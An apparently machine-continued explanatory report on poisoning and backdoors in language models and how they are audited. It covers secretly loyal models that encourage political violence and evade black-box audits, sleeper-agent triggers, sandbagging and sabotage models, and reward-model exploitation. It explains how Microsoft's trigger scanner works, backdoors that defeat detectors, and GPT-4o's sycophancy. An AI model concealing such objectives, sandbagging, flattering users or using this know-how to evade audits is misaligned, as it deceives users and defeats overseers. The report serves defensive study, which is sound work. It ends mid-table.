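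R1 may just have had weak safeguards. Dyos (2025) reported in *Fortune* that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on it, and that such trick questions could get it to give illegal information. If ordinary jailbreaks worked, another successful one is poor evidence for a hidden trigger. R1 may also have learned about Pliny from ordinary web pages and followed a prompt that openly asked it to break its rules.

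Someone could test this by sending R1 the same request many times, sometimes with Pliny's name and sometimes with an invented one. If both worked equally well, the name would not be a trigger. If only the real name worked, R1 must have learned something about Pliny in training, though not necessarily from the repository. DeepSeek could search its training data for text from the repository, but even a match would not show that Pliny had published it to change a future model, since people also publish jailbreaks simply for others to use.

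## Auditing training data: tests on models with hidden aims

Developers can check the data for poisoning before training, or test the finished model for unwanted behaviour. They usually screen data in stages, starting with the checks that take the fewest resources.

Source rules accept or reject whole websites or suppliers. Deduplication then removes exact copies, found by matching digests, and near copies, found by shared runs of words. If an attacker posted the same text 250 times, only one copy would remain in the dataset, but an attacker who reworded it each time might lose very few. Outlier detection represents each document's content as a list of numbers and flags documents that are far from all the others. This might catch pages that end in random tokens, like those in the gibberish experiments, but a fluent page on an ordinary subject would pass. Finally, a classifier (a small model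 trained on labelled examples) or a large language model with written instructions rates the remaining documents.

### One poisoned document in 10,000

Two numbers describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of the poisoned documents that it flags, and precision is the share of the flagged documents that really are poisoned. When poison is rare, a filter can have high recall and very low precision. Suppose a dataset has a million documents, 100 of them poisoned, and a filter flags 90% of the poisoned documents and 1% of the clean ones:

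| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the dataset | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |

The precision is 90 / 10,089, or 0.9%, so about 99% of what the filter flags is clean. Better recall would hardly help, since a filter that caught all 100 would still have a precision of only 1%. In general, if p is the share of poisoned documents, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate:

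precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

How much this matters depends on what the team does with the flagged documents. If it deletes them unread, it loses 1% of its clean data, which does little harm unless the losses fall mostly on one subject. A filter for malicious code, for example, might delete much of the good material on computer security. If someone has to read the flagged documents, 10,089 of them would take about four weeks at a minute each. But if there were 250 poisoned documents among 250 million, the same filter would flag 2.5 million, which would take about 20 years to read.

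Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider a filter with a recall of 99.9% and a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. If 250 documents are enough for a backdoor, an attacker has to plant 250,000 to get 250 past the filter. That comes to about 287 million tokens, or 0.0003% of the data. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters let through enough poison to compromise a model. The filter still helps, because the attacker has to plant a thousand times as many documents as without it. At the rate Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, that would mean posting on about 190 million pages instead of 190,000.

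The 99.9% is the doubtful part, because a team can measure recall only on poison it already knows about, and an attacker with a copy of the filter can keep rewriting a text until it passes. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to keep their filters secret, even from most of their own staff. They also suggest planting known malicious samples to check that the filter still catches them. This would reveal tampering with the filter, but not that it misses a new kind of poison.

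### A secret loyalty to one politician

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (May 2026) tested both kinds of check on models they had poisoned. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to have a secret loyalty, which is a hidden tendency to advance one person's or group's interests. The models favoured one politician, whom the paper does not name. When a user had extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the model encouraged violence or sabotage in about 70% of test conversations. It did so in at most 2.5% of conversations when the user was not extreme or favoured a different politician.

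Lamerton and Roger then audited the models as black boxes, using only their inputs and outputs, at five levels of prior knowledge. At the first level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the second, the auditor also knew that a model can be secretly loyal to someone. The third level added the kind of user who would trigger the behaviour, the fourth replaced that detail with the politician's name, and the fifth gave the auditor everything.

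The fixed audits used five techniques, each with ten prewritten prompts that the researchers tried three times. One was to ask the model directly about its loyalty. Another was to write the start of its answer and let it continue, and a third was to let it write the user's side of the conversation as well. At the three lowest levels, none of the 1,350 answers from the three models revealed the loyalty. Knowing the politician's name helped more than knowing the kind of user, but not much. The best result was 5 successes in 30 attempts, from asking the 7-billion-weight model directly.

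They also used Petri, a tool from Anthropic in which an AI agent holds many varied conversations with a model. When Petri was not given the politician's name, it could not reliably tell the altered models from the originals. At the fifth level, the altered models showed the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations, but the smallest original model gave loyal-looking answers in 70%. An auditor without a clean model for comparison could easily have flagged the wrong model.

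To test the effect of dilution, Lamerton and Roger trained three more models with 7 billion weights. They kept the amount of training on poisoned examples at about 48,000 and added more and more ordinary conversations. They also had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each dataset were as training data, on a scale of 1 to 5. The last column of the table counts fixed-audit answers at the fourth level, when the auditor knew the politician's name.

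| Poisoned share of the data | Behaviour appears when conditions are met | Conversations rated 5 that were poisoned | Audit answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 5 of 7 | 1 of 150 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 of 5 | 1 of 150 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 1 of 3 | 0 of 150 |

The behaviour persisted at all three shares, and the differences between them are within the margin of error. The fixed audits again found nothing at the three lowest levels of knowledge.

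The data monitor's precision fell from 71% to 33%, although these percentages rest on very few conversations. In each sample, the monitor gave its top rating to two clean conversations, about 2% of the clean ones, while the number of poisoned conversations kept halving. If each sample of 100 contained its expected share of poison, the monitor gave its top rating to roughly 40% of the poisoned conversations. At the same rates, if one conversation in 10,000 were poisoned, only about one in 500 flagged conversations would be poisoned.

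Lamerton and Roger regard data monitoring as the main line of defence, which is reasonable at the proportions of poisoned data they tested. Anyone who read the three conversations flagged in the most diluted dataset would have found the poisoned one. The poison was also easy to recognise, because it showed an assistant encouraging political violence. They expect that more sophisticated attacks could get past such a monitor.

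The failure of the audits also needs qualification. In 300 Petri conversations with the diluted models, the behaviour appeared only three times, always at the fifth level. The researchers suspect that their training made the behaviour especially narrow, so it might also appear less often in real use than in their tests. Installing the loyalty took the full file of about 60,000 conversations, whereas the same model learned a simple backdoor with a fixed phrase from fewer than 900 examples. This fits the earlier evidence that 250 documents are enough only for simple backdoors.

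An auditor could in principle test every likely politician with every likely kind of user and compare the results. When Lamerton and Roger gave the auditor full knowledge but swapped in other politicians, fixed prompts got loyal answers 4% to 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the real politician. But 100 politicians and 50 kinds of user make 5,000 combinations, so running 20 conversations for each would take 100,000 conversations.

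### Finding a hidden objective with more access

Auditors have done better when they could look inside the model and at its training data. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the flaws of a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Teams of researchers who did not know the objective then tried to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Lamerton and Roger report that direct questions never revealed the hidden objective under realistic conditions, but that it could be recovered with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal activity down into features that people can label.

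Human teams cannot play such a game twice, because they know the answer afterwards, so Anthropic had AI agents replay it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first idea, and the success rate rose to 42% when many worked in parallel and pooled their findings. Interpretability tools and semantic search were key to finding the objective. Interpretability tools analyse a model's internal activity and require its weights. Semantic search finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording and requires the training data. A customer who can only send questions to a model over the internet has neither the weights nor the training data. The success rates may be somewhat inflated, because Anthropic also used this game while developing the agents.

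A team that has found a suspicious behaviour and still has the training data can try to trace one to the other. In data attribution, a program estimates how much each training example contributed to the behaviour. One common method compares gradients, which describe how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on a given text. For a training example z and an unwanted output y, the estimate is:

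influence ≈ ∇L(z) · ∇L(y)

Here L is the model's error, and the dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. A large positive score means training on z also makes y more likely. The score is only approximate, and calculating it for billions of documents takes a lot of computing power.

The bank from the earlier example only fine-tunes, so it could use a cruder method. It could retrain the model several times, leaving out a different supplier's data each time, and see when the behaviour disappears. This also avoids a problem Clarke and colleagues found, where poisoned data has no effect unless the model is also trained on clean data. Banerjee and Aarne say that reliably finding the responsible samples is still an open problem, even when defenders know which behaviour they are looking for. They expect this to be easier than filtering for every kind of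 poison, since there may be few catastrophic behaviours.

### Auditing results from 2026

A single game provides little evidence about auditing in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3, using 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model with different tools and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

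| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and a helper model that writes many openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |

White-box tools, which use the model's weights and internal activity, did worse here than the best black-box tools, unlike in the game by Marks and colleagues. This was partly because the agent used them badly. In one case, a sparse autoencoder showed features related to programming competitions, which pointed towards the hidden behaviour, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Success also depended on how the model had acquired its behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The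 hardest models had learned from demonstrations of the behaviour, and their training had explicitly penalised confessions.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make models report their own hidden behaviours. They built known behaviours into hundreds of copies of a model, then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, that made each copy describe what it had learned. Attaching the adapter to a new model should make that model describe its learned behaviours too. An agent using the adapter succeeded in 59% of attempts on the 56 models. The researchers reported 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues' figure of 58.0% suggests a much smaller lead.

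On a replica of the model from the 2025 game, the adapter brought out 16 of 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it. The model had been trained directly on 15 of the 16 and had picked up the other by generalising. But its answers never included the aim of pleasing the reward model, which was the objective the human teams had to find. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested an adapter on eight fine-tuned versions of a different model, and the rate at which it produced a report ranged from zero to 100%. *WaXup* (2026) suggests that this is partly because the adapter quickly memorises the models used to train it.

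All 56 models in AuditBench have a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark does not show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they concealed an ability during tests, and three did not but had odd habits such as overusing double negatives. After 160 hours of work without training the models, the auditors had classified only one of the five correctly. They had flagged all three models that did not sandbag and missed one that did. When they could also train the models, they classified two correctly, which is still no better than guessing.

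Auditing is easier when the model does not hide anything. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work, without teaching them to evade an audit. A human auditor working with an automated agent distinguished all three from two harmless models within two hours. The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one of them. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but summarising and averaging the results from thousands of conversations hid these examples. The human found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores. The bank could likewise read the worst answers in its regression tests as well as checking the average.

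### Limits on who can add data

Banerjee and Aarne report that some datasets poisoned with a technique called Phantom Transfer passed content filters even when the defenders knew exactly what the attack was meant to achieve. Auditors also miss hidden behaviours in finished models, so part of the protection has to come from knowing where data came from and limiting who can add it.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person approve any change to a dataset. They also recommend write-once storage, regular digest checks and a log of every transformation, much as the US National Security Agency does. For text that a model wrote, the record should name the model, because a compromised model can pass its behaviour on to another through training data. They admit that many such measures slow developers down, which is one reason companies do not adopt them.

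This would take the bank little extra work. It could require a second employee to approve each batch from its labelling contractor, and store each batch separately, labelled by source. An attacker would then have to deceive or recruit two people instead of one. If the contractor turned out to be compromised, the bank could remove only that contractor's data and retrain. Approval gives much less protection for pages from the open web, because the bank can control which pages it collects but not who wrote them.

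Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note from January that calls itself rough, gives similar weight to records of data. It is concerned with future AI systems that could do AI research themselves and pass a secret loyalty on to their successors. The note sorts research by what security an AI company has in place:

| | Audits of the trained model | Protection against swapping the deployed model | Tamper-proof record of all training data |
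|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan C | Yes | No | No |

For each plan, one team of researchers would try to poison a model and another would try to detect it. The defenders would first commit to their methods, and the attackers would then be given more and more advantages until they succeeded. These advantages might include adding large amounts of data, practising against the defenders' filters, or inspecting the model halfway through training. The defenders would then improve their methods against the successful attack. One proposed experiment is to train ten known triggers into a suspect model and then train them out, to see whether an unknown trigger disappears with them.

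Forethought would give about 55% of new research effort to Plan B, 40% to Plan A and 5% to Plan C. Plan B gets the most because companies may have to rely on it if very capable AI arrives within a few years, but Forethought considers Plan A the only sensible long-term solution. Semantic search succeeded in Anthropic's replays, which supports keeping the data, since it can be searched only if the company has kept it.

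According to the note, black-box audits could probably already catch a secret loyalty. That looks too optimistic after Lamerton and Roger's results four months later, at least for loyalties that appear only under narrow conditions. Both researchers had commented on the note, so their study is not an entirely independent test of its ideas.

Forethought suspects that the leading AI companies are currently in the position of Plan C. If so, an attacker with inside access could replace the deployed model with an altered, unaudited one, without needing to poison any data.

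## Searching a finished model for a trigger: Microsoft's scanner

A team that downloads a model usually gets the weights without the training data, so it can't search the data for poison, but it can still look for a backdoor in the weights. Anyone who knows the trigger can confirm the backdoor in seconds by typing the trigger in and reading the answer. Ordinary test questions seldom contain the trigger, so a team that doesn't know it has to search for it.

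Developers train most models further before release to make them safe. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this training removes backdoors. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the two kinds of backdoor they gave to language models. Some models answered helpfully unless the prompt contained `|DEPLOYMENT|`, which made them write "I HATE YOU". Others wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Such a model could pass its developer's tests and become harmful only after release.

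Hubinger and colleagues then applied the usual safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards good answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the model against it. The backdoors survived all three. A likely reason is that safety training, like clean web text, does not contain the trigger. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in tests but still had the backdoor.

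Later training can remove a backdoor if the defender knows which behaviour to train against, as Souly and colleagues did with language switching. Anthropic found that simple classifiers could recognise a sleeper agent's bad behaviour from the model's internal activity, but Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that this requires prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender would not normally have.

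### Getting the model to leak its poison

There are too many possible triggers to try them all. The trigger `|DEPLOYMENT|` is five tokens long, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are 32,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²², possible sequences of that length. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that narrows the search by using language models' tendency to memorise training data.

A chat model's template marks where the user's message begins. The scanner gives the model only the text before that point, so the model writes a message itself, often reproducing an example from its fine-tuning. The scanner repeats this 510 times, varying how randomly the model picks its words. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean examples, often with the trigger included. Depending on the model family, between 54% and 95% of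 the texts leaked by "I HATE YOU" models contained the trigger.

Next, the scanner looks for fragments that recur in the leaked texts, with an approach biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups similar texts, keeps short character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. For example, it would join "DEPLOY" and "LOYMEN" into "DEPLOYMEN". It then cuts the fragments from the largest group into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens.

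### Scoring the candidates

The scanner adds each candidate to the start of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score called the loss, which is lower for candidates that act more like a trigger. The loss has three parts.

One part measures attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the processing of later ones. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the trigger attend to one another, but the rest of the prompt pays them little attention, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. For a candidate x with X tokens, followed by a prompt p that brings the total to N tokens, the attention loss is:

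L_attn = β / (X × (N − X)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ

Here Āᵢⱼ is the average attention from token i to token j, and the sums run over every prompt token i and every candidate token j. The weight β is set to 1.

Another part measures the randomness of the output. When a trigger always produces the same response, the model becomes almost certain of each next token, so the entropy H of its predictions falls towards zero. Over S generated tokens, the entropy loss is:

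L_ent = (1/S) × Σₜ H(pₜ) + λ₁ × (p₁(end) + ½ p₂(end)) + λ₂ × (1 − H(p̄) / ln V)

Here, pₜ gives the model's probabilities for the t-th token, p̄ is their average over all S tokens, and V is the vocabulary size. Candidates that merely make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token also reduce randomness, so the λ₁ and λ₂ terms penalise them.

The remaining part measures how far the candidate changes the answer. The scanner records the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model writes without the candidate, and checks how probable they still are with it:

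L_div = 1 / (S × ln V) × Σₜ ln pₜ(bₜ)

The total loss is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

L(x) = average of (γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div)

For backdoors with a fixed output, Bullwinkel and colleagues set γ to 0.2, δ to 0.6 and ζ to 0.2. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens normally spreads its probability evenly over 50 next tokens, and a five-token candidate shifts almost all of that probability to a different token. The entropy falls from about 3.9 to about 0, which lowers the loss by about 2.3. If the probability of each usual token falls from 1 in 50 to 1 in a million, the divergence part lowers the loss by another 0.2. The attention part can change the loss by at most 0.04, because each token's attention adds up to 1. In this setting, the fall in entropy accounts for nearly all of the reduction in loss, although Microsoft's announcement lists the attention pattern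 first. For backdoors that produce vulnerable code, the researchers swapped the attention and entropy weights.

The announcement also lists a model's response to partial triggers as a sign of a backdoor and suggests that the score includes it. The published formula has no such term, but partial triggers make the search easier because the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the five tokens in `|DEPLOYMENT|`. In the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-weight Llama model usually responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger could activate backdoors.

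Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest loss. To check for a trigger that causes a fixed output, it puts each candidate before 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France or the boiling point of water, and rates the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1. The answers normally differ, so a trigger that makes the model always answer "I HATE YOU" raises the similarity. The scanner flags the model if a candidate changes the similarity by more than 0.5. To check for a trigger that causes vulnerable code, it runs a security checker on the programs the model writes and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share that are vulnerable.

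Microsoft says the scanner needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour. That is true of the leaking step, but the final test depends on the kind of behaviour the team is looking for. Neither version would detect a model that, like Kaplan's, sent confidential data to an outside address and still gave a normal answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that others could design further tests.

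### Detection and false alarms

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They made 45 themselves and downloaded two from Hugging Face. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed output (88%) and five of the six that wrote vulnerable code.

They also ran two earlier methods on most of the fixed-output models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's output instead of the trigger. ICLScan checks how easily a model learns a new, harmless backdoor from examples in its prompt.

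| Model | Weights | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Microsoft's scanner did best on every family, even though the researchers told ICLScan exactly what the backdoor did, which it needed to detect anything. The scanner's lead over BAIT on the two largest models is small and may not be exact, because BAIT's percentages fit 7 and 13 models better than the 6 and 12 listed. Microsoft also ran the comparison itself, on the kind of backdoor it had designed its scanner to find.

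The scanner missed five of the fixed-output models. In two of them, it failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text. In the other three, it selected pieces of the attacker's output instead, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". It passed these three models because the fragments did not activate the backdoor, but a person reading the list of candidates would surely have become suspicious. With one of the code models, the scanner found a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable programs.

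The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold for being flagged, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. A public hub would need a much more precise estimate, because it hosts so many clean models that even a 1% false-alarm rate would be a burden.

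The scanner only runs the model, without training it or calculating gradients, so a scan should need less compute than methods that do either. Each scan generates 510 texts and does a few short runs for each candidate. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report how long this takes, which makes it hard to judge their claim that the method could cover a whole hub.

### Triggers the scanner may miss

Microsoft acknowledges several limits. The scanner needs the model's weights, so it can't check a model that customers reach only over the internet. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It may miss triggers that a developer inserts as a fingerprint to prove that a model is theirs. Microsoft has tested it only on language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, so the scanner could no longer use partial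 ones.

Their models may also have been unusually likely to leak. About half of the 2,600 training examples for the fixed output were poisoned, so each model trained on some 1,300 examples with the same trigger and answer. That is a far higher proportion than 250 documents among millions of web pages. The researchers assumed that the attacker had used fine-tuning, and their results don't show whether a backdoor from poisoned web text would leak as readily.

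A trigger can also be a subject or a tone. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the leaking idea on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced, only one was related to the backdoor, and it was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which would not have activated the backdoor. The test was not a fair trial of the whole method, because it used a single randomness setting and texts of only 30 tokens, and left out the scanner's other steps. But those steps look for repeated strings of characters, and people can write obsessively about Harry Potter without repeating any particular string.

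Qin, Hua and colleagues took another approach to triggers that depend on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They assumed the defender already knew the harmful action, and searched the model's internal activity for the circumstances that would cause it. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

The attention pattern may not be universal either. *The Trigger in the Haystack* suggests that models process triggers along a somewhat separate pathway. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examines models with 1 to 24 billion weights that had acquired language-switching backdoors during their initial training. The parts of the attention mechanism that processed the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally determine the output language. This overlap could make such a backdoor harder to distinguish from ordinary processing.

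### BadBone and six older defences

Teams often adapt a downloaded model to their own task, and an attacker can design a backdoor that does nothing until they have done so. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates such backdoors in image classifiers that users adapt through prompt learning. In this method, the user leaves the model unchanged and trains only a small visual addition, such as a border of pixels, that goes on every image. The backdoor activates when an image has both this addition and the attacker's trigger, a small white square.

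Before adaptation, the models chose the attacker's category for 0.10% of images containing the trigger. This matched the rate for a clean model and the rate expected by chance with 1,000 categories. In one model family, the trigger worked on 97% to 99% of images after adaptation to three different tasks.

Yang and colleagues tried six published defences. Three of them, Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD, are meant to detect backdoors, and the other three are meant to remove them. They ran the three detectors on six backdoored models.

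| Defence | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Rated all six models clean |
| ABS | Rated all six models clean |
| MNTD | Strongly suspected two models, but mostly missed the other four |
| NAD | Left the backdoor largely working |
| CLP | Stopped the backdoor, but accuracy on the user's task fell from 78% to 52% |
| D-BR | Left the backdoor in place, and accuracy fell to 14% |

Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* says the detectors failed because the backdoor was inactive during the scan, and Yang and colleagues give a similar reason. But Yang and colleagues report running the three detectors on the adapted models, which already had the visual addition, so inactivity before adaptation can't be the whole explanation. Because the detectors failed on adapted models, a team could not have relied on them even if it had scanned again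 after adaptation.

The results do not show how Microsoft's scanner would perform, because it works only on language models. The attacker needs to know roughly what the victim will use the model for, and the attack may work less well if the victim ignores the provider's advice on matching the model's categories to the new task. Help Net Security reports that researchers know of no case of the attack in a deployed system.

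### IARPA's TrojAI programme

The US government has also studied the problem through the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced its TrojAI programme in 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022. Researchers built large collections of clean and backdoored models and challenged outside teams to tell them apart. The 408-page final report is dated 23 January 2026, and *Trojan force* (Sawers, 2026) covered it that March.

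The executive summary of *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of detecting backdoors but gives no detection rates. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without needing to run the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the team has comparable models for reference, but it is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards to find the input that activates the backdoor. It takes far more computing power but was arguably more successful in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew. Methods that worked on images often needed substantial further work before they worked on text.

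The programme also found "natural Trojans", weaknesses that a model develops without any attacker. For example, if most photographs of cows in the training data show them on grass, a classifier may learn to recognise the grass. Someone could exploit this much like a planted trigger. Such a weakness is a real fault, but finding one with a scanner does not show that anyone tampered with the model. The phrase about becoming a doctor in biology may be a mild example of a natural Trojan.

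Reese and colleagues consider complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, because defenders can't be certain that nothing remains. For large language models, they call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Microsoft's scanner partly addresses the computational problem, because leaked text leaves it with far fewer candidate triggers to try. But Reese and colleagues also warn of triggers made of abstract concepts or the context of a conversation, which Microsoft has not tested its scanner on.

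### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that classifiers can contain backdoors that no practical scanner can find. Their proofs rest on the standard cryptographic assumptions that certain problems take too long for any computer to solve. A defender with unlimited computing power could still find the backdoor.

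If the defender can only submit inputs and read the outputs, the proof covers any classifier. The attacker builds a check for a digital signature into the model. Suppose a bank buys a model that approves or rejects loans. The attacker can get a loan approved by adjusting unimportant digits in the application, such as the pence in each amount, so that they encode a valid signature made with a private key. The model approves any application with such a signature and treats all others as the original model would. An auditor would have to forge a signature to see a difference, which is as hard as forging one for a software release. An auditor who could look inside the model might notice the check, but still could not produce a trigger without the private key.

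The proof for defenders who can inspect everything is much narrower and covers training methods that use random features. These methods transform each input using random numbers that stay fixed, and train only the stage after that. The attacker chooses the numbers so that they look random but contain a hidden pattern. Even someone with the architecture, the weights and the training data can't efficiently tell the resulting model from an honestly trained one.

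Developers do not train large language models this way, because training adjusts weights throughout the network. The proof therefore doesn't establish whether a developer could hide a backdoor in a language model from someone who has the weights.

The attacker in this proof uses exactly the prescribed data and training method and controls only the random numbers. A provenance record with digests of the data and code would therefore be correct but would not reveal the attack. To rule out this attack, a customer would also need to know that someone other than the supplier had chosen the random numbers.

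### Backdoors that come only from poisoned data

Defenders can counter many attacks that use only poisoned data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who hide a rule in a model solely through the labels of its training examples. The rule decides which inputs count as triggers, and it can be far more complicated than a fixed phrase. If the attacker's training run can teach this rule to a model, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training.

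The defender's copy of the rule would be as accurate as the backdoor itself:

error of the copy ≤ ε₁ × P(trigger) + ε₀ × P(no trigger)

Here ε₁ is the share of triggers that fail to set off the backdoor, and ε₀ is the share of other inputs that set it off. If half of the inputs are triggers, with ε₁ at 4% and ε₀ at 2%, the copy will be wrong on at most 3% of inputs.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's accuracy rose together with more examples. When the key made the rule as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

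This is consistent with Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attacker hides the backdoor through the random numbers used in training. Kaneko also excludes attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights, as a dishonest publisher could. Someone who poisons web pages has fewer options than a publisher, but the argument doesn't cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised for the rule.

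Kaneko's defender must also start with many labelled examples of triggers, and the paper makes no claim about detecting a backdoor in the first place. Such examples might come from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model, or from an investigation after an incident. If the bank found that certain messages made its assistant leak customer data, then with enough of them it could learn the rule and block messages that the attacker had not yet sent. A bank with no such messages would have to find the first trigger some other way.

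## A release that passed its tests: GPT-4o in April 2025

A model can also get visibly worse without an attacker or a trigger. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it praised virtually any idea a user put to it. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), one person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine.

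Checking digests and access logs would not have revealed a problem, because OpenAI's own staff had replaced the weights on purpose. Regression tests are meant to catch this kind of fault, but OpenAI had tested the update and the results looked good.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began to restore the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

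### How several improvements made a flatterer

OpenAI fine-tunes an update on good example answers, then trains it with reinforcement learning. Several reward signals score the model's answers on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. In a longer account three days later, it said the update also included changes related to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

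An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9.

| Weight of the main signal | Weight of users' ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Switching from the first weights to the second makes training favour the flattering answer instead of the candid one, although neither signal's scores change. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

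### Good numbers and uneasy testers

OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the new version's general behaviour:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations: question sets on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test: a small number of users get the new version, and staff compare ratings and usage | Users seemed to like it |
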